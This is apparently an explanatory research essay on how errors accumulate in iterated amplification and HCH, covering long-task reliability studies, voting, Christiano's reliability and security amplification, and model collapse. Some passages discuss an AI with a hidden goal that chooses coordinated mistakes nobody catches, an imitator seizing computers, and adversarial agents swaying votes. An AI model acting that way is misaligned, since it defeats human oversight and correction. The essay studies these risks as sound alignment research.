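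Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumption with a very simple task. A model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and at every turn it had to add one more word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy at single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. With a completely correct record, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, so the models had partly learned to continue a series of mistakes.

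Models that reasoned before answering did not imitate their own mistakes. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. In a tree, each copy starts with an empty record, which might also prevent this, unless someone passes the earlier mistakes on to it.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a test closer to a chain of separate copies, because every step was a new session. They asked 19 models to edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then undo each edit, over 20 steps in total, so a perfect model would return the original. The three best models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors.

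| Model | Score after 2 steps | Score after 20 steps | Expected after 20 steps at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies the first loss ten times in a row. The models did better than that, as one would expect if errors depend on the particular document and edit. The edits eventually repeated, and a document can't lose the same content twice. Most models also returned Python code almost perfectly while badly damaging other kinds of document. Scores on short tests did not reliably predict scores on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after two steps, at 91.5 and 91.1, but scored 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

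Other evidence looks more like a constant rate of failure per step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined 10,664 runs by nine models and compared how well three curves fitted the results. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which each additional step reduces success by the same proportion. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, and some strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed.

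*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate for METR's software tasks too. If the rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human would need, should be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a ratio of 4 to 6. Toby Ord, who proposed the constant rate, concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

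Zhao objects that the success curve can't show this. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1 per hour. The average rate starts at 0.55 per hour. After three hours, most of the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to 0.16, although no task's failure rate has changed. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that stay constant, or even rise, within each task.

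Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments on two reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. If this holds generally, splitting work into small separate questions could make each step easier.

All these figures go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Better models can complete longer chains before failing, but amplification proposals use trees of any size, and larger trees require higher accuracy.

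### Why a tree of size *N* may need an error near 1/*N*

Christiano raised this requirement in the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 announcement of the imitator that asks for help. He supposed that we want a catastrophe to be at most 1 + ε times as likely as it would be with the real person. He thought ε might have to be as low as 1/*N* for HCH.

Suppose the imitator is at most 1 + ε times as likely as the person to take any given action. A particular pattern of actions across *N* copies can then be up to (1 + ε)ᴺ times as likely as it would be if the person took every action. If ε is 1%, this factor is 3.3 for a tree of 121 copies and a number with more than 4,000 digits for a tree of a million. If ε is 1/*N*, the factor is never more than about 2.7, however large the tree.

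How closely the imitator must match the person depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a single copy's action can cause it, and the imitator is 1% more likely than the person to take that action on every question, the risk for the whole tree rises by at most 1%. The allowed error per answer must shrink as the number of answers, *N*, grows if the catastrophe needs many copies to act together, for instance by each adding one harmless-looking part to a harmful plan. It must also shrink if the imitator has a fixed small chance of doing something the person never would. To keep the total risk from such behavior below 1%, the chance per answer must be below about 0.01/*N*.

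Log loss leads to a similar requirement. The expected excess losses of the individual answers add up over the whole tree. An average excess of 0.001 bits per answer comes to 0.12 bits for 121 people, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference between any outcome's probability in the imitated tree and in the real one to about 20 percentage points. For a million people the total is 1,000 bits, and the inequality guarantees nothing. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point at that size, the average excess would have to be about 3 ten-billionths of a bit per answer.

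Christiano worried that such accuracy would require too many questions to the person, because their number has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. To keep any pattern of actions across the tree at most 1% more likely, the imitator would have to ask the person about 12,000 questions for a tree of 121 people and 100 million for a tree of a million. Christiano suggested a possible solution: the predictors would also learn from what the real person would have done elsewhere in the tree, so that a single guarantee might cover the whole tree. He said he hadn't thought about it in years and asked whether Cohen considered it feasible.

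### Mistakes that people in the tree catch

These requirements assume that nobody notices a mistake, but real people check what their assistants tell them. Suppose each person in the tree makes her own mistake 1% of the time, and otherwise answers wrongly only when she relies on a wrong answer from one of her three helpers. The table shows how often the answer at the top is wrong if each person notices and corrects a given share of her helpers' wrong answers.

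| Wrong answers caught | Top answer wrong, 121 people | Top answer wrong, unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Always |
| 50% | 12% | 77% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Each person has three helpers, so mistakes multiply on the way up unless she catches more than two thirds of them. If she does, mistakes die out, and the tree can grow indefinitely with hardly any further loss of accuracy. The error rate then doesn't need to be near 1/*N* for mistakes that people can recognize. Someone comparing two flats would probably question a bus fare of €375, but might well accept a count of 20 journeys a month instead of 40.

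The imitator also has to reproduce the person's checking of her helpers' answers, and it might fail to. If the helpers are nearly always right, she nearly always accepts their answers. Suppose she catches 80% of wrong answers and her imitator catches only 8%. In a tree of 121 imitators, the top answer would then be wrong 59% of the time, instead of 2.3% if they caught as many as she does. If only one helper's answer in 10,000 was wrong in the training record, this failure would add about 0.0002 bits per answer to the average loss. Catching a wrong answer is rare and consequential, and it may take a lot of computation to predict, since checking an answer can be as much work as producing it.

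### How splitting changes the questions

In that example, wrong answers are a hundred times as common in use as in training. Amplification can cause such shifts even if nobody makes a mistake, because it changes what people are asked. People are seldom asked in ordinary life to estimate how many bus journeys a stranger makes in a month without being told why, but most of the questions in a tree may be like this.

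The average excess loss in training depends on how common each kind of situation is in the record. The same situations can be more or less common in a tree, so the average there can be very different. The earlier imitator's average of 0.001 bits comes entirely from an excess of 10 bits at one step in 10,000. If splitting makes that situation come up in one question in ten, the average rises to 1 bit. A tree of 121 people then contains about 12 such questions, and the imitator gives the person's answer to each only about once in a thousand times.

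The shift could also help the imitator. Dividing a strange problem into ordinary sums and simple factual questions would replace rare inputs with common ones. Whether this happens depends on the problem and on how the person likes to divide it. But choosing how to divide an unusual problem is still an unusual decision, and all the resulting subproblems depend on it.

One remedy is to record answers to questions that come up inside the tree, so that the predictor trains on the kind of question it will face. In the experiments by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, the predictor learned from decisions made with the help of the current agent, much as DAgger learns from situations that the imitator reaches. But a situation that comes up once in a tree of a million people will probably be missing from a record of 10,000 answers collected there.

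Yudkowsky had a related worry in 2018. As he understood the plan, each copy would work for one day and pass messages to others, and nobody would see the whole. He doubted that a practical imitation would remain a good person under such "odd strains". Longer working periods would make the arrangement less strange, but each training example would take longer to collect.

### Competence or alignment

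In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Hubinger, another participant described the plan as copying a trusted man called Bob and running the copy a million times faster, and suggested that the main difficulty was finding a Bob who could be trusted that far. Yudkowsky answered that copies accurate enough for this would come years too late, and that the imperfect copies available before then would kill everyone if they were scaled up to do huge amounts of work. The participant then restated Yudkowsky's view as a claim about the accuracy of copying, which would hold even if the errors were random rather than adversarial. Yudkowsky said that this was closer to what he meant. He added that even a faithful copy of Bob would break if pushed far enough, but that he expected HCH to fail long before that.

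Hubinger agreed that this objection applies to plain imitative amplification. He said that if all we know about a model is that it behaves much like Bob, it is unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train, because it may well have a goal of its own that happens to produce similar behavior. He wanted a model that is *trying* to imitate what an amplified Bob would do.

Such a model could be dangerous too, since it might seize computers in order to imitate Bob more accurately. Hubinger proposed defining its goal in terms of its own actions rather than the state of the world. It would then have no reason to acquire resources, as long as learning about the world didn't change its idea of what counts as its action. He believed simple agents of this kind exist. Yudkowsky was confused and asked whether Hubinger was thinking of an old-fashioned chess program with a known objective rather than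 a modern trained network. Hubinger said he was only describing which model to aim for, and that finding a training process to produce it was a separate problem.

A model that sincerely tries to imitate Bob can still imitate him badly, so Hubinger's proposal changes the likely effect of errors but doesn't remove the need for accuracy. Random errors will almost certainly spoil some part of a large enough project, but they are unlikely to add up to the disaster Yudkowsky feared. A model with its own goal, however, can choose mistakes that work together and that nobody will catch.

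Christiano had aimed for the same separation in his 2018 replies to Yudkowsky, where he wanted mistakes to reduce competence but not alignment. Amplification would have to deal with any incompetence as a further problem, and the imitators had to be ones that "definitely don't do problematic optimization". Yudkowsky objected that this might not be enough even with well-meaning people. If good people each operate one small part of a computer and none of them understands the program, their goodness doesn't affect what the program does. Christiano agreed that a tree of aligned people could carry out a harmful search for solutions without knowing it. But he thought people could divide hard problems in ways that avoid this, and proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

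## Repeated rounds of amplification and the use of voting

Copies of an imitator cost little, so a tree can put each question to three copies and use the answer that at least two of them give. If there are two possible answers and each copy errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%. A tree of 121 imitated people who each err 1% of the time fails 70% of the time without voting, but about 3.5% of the time with a vote on every question.

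These figures assume that errors occur at random. The imitators in the table all have an average error rate of 1%, but they make their errors in different places.

| Where the errors fall | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every question | 1% | 0.03% | 0.000001% |
| 10% chance on one question in 10 | 1% | 0.28% | 0.009% |
| 50% chance on one question in 50 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
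| 90% chance on one question in 90 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.11% |
| Certain on one question in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Voting lowers the error rate on a question if it starts below one half and raises it if it starts above. On a question that the imitator gets wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 97% of the time. If an imitator gives the person's answer once in a thousand times and its wrong answers are all the same, a majority of three gives the person's answer about 3 times in a million.

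Voting also removes rare behavior that is correct. A majority vote of three perfect imitators of the insurance clerk would refer only 2.8% of ordinary-looking claims instead of her 10%, and a majority vote of nine would refer about 0.09%. If she refers these claims as random checks for fraud, voting would eliminate most of the checks even though no copy made a mistake.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

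In 2016, Christiano proposed a more flexible form of voting, which he called reliability amplification. He modeled the starting agent as aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The procedure for a single decision is as follows.

1. Draw three agents at random from the mixture.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each one proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of.
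4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

The probability that at least two of the three are adversaries is about 3ε², and the probability that exactly one is an adversary is about 3ε. If the group chose a proposal at random, a lone adversary would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would be back at ε. The procedure therefore works only if aligned agents can recognize good proposals, or each other, better than chance. If ε is 1%, the failure rate falls to about 0.3% when a lone adversary wins 10% of the time, and to 0.03% when it never wins.

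The copies need to discuss their answers because many questions have more than one good answer. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one, a vote can't single out the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1%.

Tasks with several steps also require a shared plan. Three agents might propose three different first steps, each based on a plan that only the agent proposing it understands. Once the group takes one of these steps, the group depends on that agent for the rest of the task. Christiano proposes that the agents develop a common plan, which the others can continue if one fails.

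The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. An adversary much smarter than the other two could dominate the discussion, or sway the choice toward a proposal whose faults they can't see. The probability that at least one of the three is an adversary is about 3ε, so if such an adversary could control the outcome, the procedure could triple the risk. Copies of one imitated person should meet this condition if their errors are ordinary mistakes, but not if the errors come from a hostile hypothesis far more capable than the person.

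Talking and voting leave each agent less time for the question itself, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. Suppose one round of it divides the failure rate by *R* and costs Δ in capability, while one round of ordinary amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and adds Δ′. It then takes log *R*′ / log *R* rounds of reliability amplification to undo the damage from one round of ordinary amplification. The system gains capability overall, at a constant failure rate, if

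Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

Suppose ordinary amplification makes failures ten times as common and adds 5 units of capability, while each round of reliability amplification removes 1 unit. If each round divides the failure rate by *R* = 3, about 2.1 rounds restore the original rate, and the net gain is 2.9 units. If the agents barely recognize bad proposals and *R* is only 1.2, restoring the rate takes 12.6 rounds, and the system ends up less capable than it started. Christiano thought some procedure would plausibly satisfy the inequality, but called this "definitely not a sure thing".

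Repeated amplification is more promising if each vote cuts the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², but only if the starting agent is reliable enough. Suppose each round builds a tree of 121 copies, takes a vote of three on every question, and distills the tree into the next model without adding errors. A single wrong answer makes the whole tree fail.

| Failure rate at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
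|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.036% | 0.005% | 0.00008% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 36% | Nearly 100% |

Without new errors, the failure rate shrinks each round if it starts below about 0.28% and grows if it starts above that. Real distillation adds errors of its own, so a failure rate of ε becomes about 363ε² plus the new errors after each round. It can settle at a stable level only if the new errors stay below about 0.07%, or one answer in 1,450. Above that, the failure rate keeps rising, however reliable the first agent was.

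### Inputs on which the agent usually fails

In the comments on Christiano's proposal, a reader objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on *every* input. If the agent is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes failure on them even more likely. The reader also asked how an agent could become untrustworthy at random, since something in the input would presumably cause it. Another reader pointed out that the votes have to be independent, and that three identical agents are no better than one.

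Christiano's definitions do assume this. An agent counts as benign only if it is benign on all inputs, so ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent, whatever the question. This assumption fits imitators poorly because many of their errors are systematic. It clearly fits only the randomness in drawing an action from the imitator's probabilities, and an imitator that always takes its most likely action has no such randomness.

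Repeated rounds can also spread an error that voting can't correct. Suppose the imitator always fails on one question in a million, and each round again builds a tree of 121 copies. If the tree splits each question the same way every time and nobody catches the mistake, the share of questions with a wrong answer rises to 0.012% after one round, 1.5% after two and 83% after three. A critic of amplification called this hidden error amplification. He expected reliability amplification to remove errors that an aligned agent could identify, but thought a hidden error would appear in different forms in thousands of copies.

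Christiano treated bad inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make the inputs that cause failures harder to find. He proposed meta-execution, in which no copy sees a whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy would see only the word "solitaire" and answer questions about it, while another would work with "a sentence made of these words" and ask about each part. The tree could understand the sentence without any copy reading it. An attacker would then have to make the copies produce the phrase themselves, which the copies could make difficult by varying their wording at random.

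Wrong but very persuasive arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge them. Christiano hoped that copies could judge each step in the abstract without reading the whole argument, for instance by asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises. He later added that meta-execution clearly can't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. One award in *Prize for probable problems*, his contest for criticisms of his research, went to a comment on security amplification. A participant in that discussion argued that a network of such agents can carry out any computation. An input might therefore make the whole system run a harmful program without corrupting any single agent.

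A more serious limitation for imitation is that security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the person. Christiano said that weaknesses introduced by the learning process would remain, and the excess loss consists entirely of those. He proposed addressing them with adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make the system fail and the developers train the system on those inputs. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals, replied that a red team finds only the kinds of failure it is capable of finding. It also needs a human judge, who won't recognize every catastrophic failure.

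### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on one very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a new copy of the model worked on each move.

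For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of all others. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 steps, which is about the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of finishing. With a lead of two votes, it would fail about 65% of the time, and with a lead of three about 0.1% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

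Several features of the task made this possible. Every prompt contained the complete strategy and the current position of the disks, so each step had one right answer, and the system could compare answers by checking whether they matched. The steps were also about equally hard. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate and use it to choose *k*. In a tree of imitated people, the person who decides how to split a new problem has no such strategy to follow, and two copies of that person may split the same problem in different but equally good ways.

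Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward such problems with a small multiplication experiment. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system combined the results. It solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This setup is closer to amplification, although each multiplication problem still has a single right answer.

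Even in the Towers of Hanoi, errors weren't entirely random. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from confused reasoning. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors. One step still took 18 votes because several copies misread which disk was on top of a peg.

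As with a simple majority, the formula favors the right answer only if each vote has more than a 50% chance of being right. If that chance were 60% at a single step, requiring a lead of three votes would still select a wrong answer 23% of the time and ruin the whole task. At 10%, the right answer would win only once in 730 times. A preliminary test would probably miss such a step. Meyerson and colleagues tried the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. By the 3/*f* rule, the full task could still contain as many as about 300 such steps.

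### Whether other models make different mistakes

Using different models might make the votes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
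| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore provide votes that are less independent. When two of three voters are wrong, they are much more likely than chance to agree and outvote the third. Some of the agreement could come from questions whose official answer is wrong, where good models would agree because they are right. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on the same question.

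Reliability amplification depends on recognizing good proposals, and shared errors make that harder too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Another test simulated up to 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews with 20 employers. In the simulation, around 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one model would probably be rejected by most of the others too.

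More attempts help less when questions differ in difficulty, even if someone can always recognize a right answer. Suppose each attempt fails half the time on every question. Then all ten of ten attempts fail on about one question in 1,000. If the failure rate instead varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the average is still one half, but all ten attempts fail on one question in 11. After a hundred attempts, one question in 101 is still unsolved. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives this kind of slow decline, a power law, for a simple model in which some inputs are inherently much harder than others.

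### Training on the answers of an unreliable overseer

Distillation can remove random errors without a vote. In 2019 and 2020, Richard Möhn tested how failures spread through amplification, in a project that Christiano funded. *Announcing the Farlamp project* says the aim was to find out whether amplification always needs explicit reliability amplification. Möhn used the program from the experiments by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei. He made the overseer, the amplified system that supplies the training answers, fail some of the time.

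In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (February 2020), Möhn reports that the trained model became more reliable than its overseer. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the model was tiny, the tasks were easy, and his mistakes made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research later that year.

The result is plausible because training can work like a vote. If an overseer gives a wrong answer at random 10% of the time, the right answer is still the most common one in the training data, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will be right. The Maia networks trained on weak chess players seem to play better than those players for the same reason. But a model that samples from its predicted probabilities would keep the 10% error rate. If the overseer always failed on certain questions, the model would learn the wrong answers to them.

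Christiano expected training by reward to have a similar protection. An overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the agent should still avoid very bad actions. He considered reliability amplification essential for schemes based on imitation, where failures would otherwise become more common with each round.

### How rare behavior disappears over generations

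Each round of amplification trains a model on answers that an earlier model helped produce. In a simpler loop, where each model only learns to reproduce the previous model's output, the models can gradually lose information about the original data, an effect called *model collapse*.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that rare cases disappear first, even if every model fits its training data perfectly. If a behavior is missing from one generation's training samples, the model gives it probability zero, and the behavior never returns. The table shows how often this would happen to something a person does once in 10,000 steps.

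| Samples per generation | Lost after one generation | Lost after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically never | Practically never |

The behavior's average frequency across many repetitions of the whole process stays the same, so it becomes more common in the repetitions where it survives. With 10,000 samples, it would survive ten generations in 16% of repetitions and be about six times as common in those. With enough samples, the behavior disappears slowly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) also found that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions with many samples.

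Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. Each generation produced continuations of the original training passages, and the next trained on them. Predictions of real text became clearly worse when the researchers kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they kept 10%. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability and less of its rarer text, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have produced.

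Some of the narrowing may have come from generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent common cases even if the model is perfect. Voting in every round would have the same effect. If a majority of three votes decided each claim, and each new model imitated the majority exactly, the clerk's 10% referral rate would fall to 2.8%, then 0.23%, then 0.0016%.

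### What changes if the original data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive generations of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. In each generation, they either replaced the old data with synthetic stories or added the synthetic stories to it. Loss on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Making the synthetic datasets larger without keeping the original data slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it.

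Their mathematical explanation uses a simple linear model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after ten generations is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because its output is a small part of a growing collection. The total then never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

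Some rare features can disappear even when the average error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, accumulating the data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when data accumulates, too much synthetic data can make the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

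Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on deleting all earlier data after every generation, which developers of large models don't do. But they think the threat to rare data is real.

Counting how often a rare behavior occurs may not reveal the problem either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators for six rounds on fresh real images mixed with the previous generator's output, some of which they deliberately distorted. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, about the intended share, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortions had pushed other items into the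 category and typical bags away from its center. An imitator of the insurance clerk could similarly keep referring 10% of claims but choose the wrong ones.

### How closely amplification resembles these experiments

In the method of Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, developers can keep the human decisions that train the predictor and add to them. Earlier versions of the agent help produce the answers that train it, so the source of those answers changes.

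Keeping the old answers would help less in amplification than in the experiments on model collapse, where the original data remain a correct standard for every later generation. Early answers in amplification come from a weaker agent, and later rounds are supposed to improve on them, so keeping them all would also preserve their mistakes. The hardest questions also have no human answers to keep.

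However, amplification can recover things that a plain copying loop would lose forever, because each tree works out its answers again from simpler questions. If the agent no longer reproduces the number of bus journeys a commuter makes in a month, a copy can count them. But the tree can't work out a habit or value that only the real person had. If the predictor leaves out the clerk's random checks, reasoning about insurance won't show how often she made them.

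*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on another model's output, as long as that source is stable. A predictor trained on a permanent human record might be such a source. The agent's own earlier answers are a less secure one. The proof also concerns statistical estimation, not agents that are supposed to improve with each round.

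Developers can generate as many machine answers as they can afford, so random sampling losses in later rounds could be very small. The record of the person's own decisions is much harder to enlarge, and if a behavior is missing from it at the start, later rounds can't restore that behavior unless the developers collect more decisions from the person.
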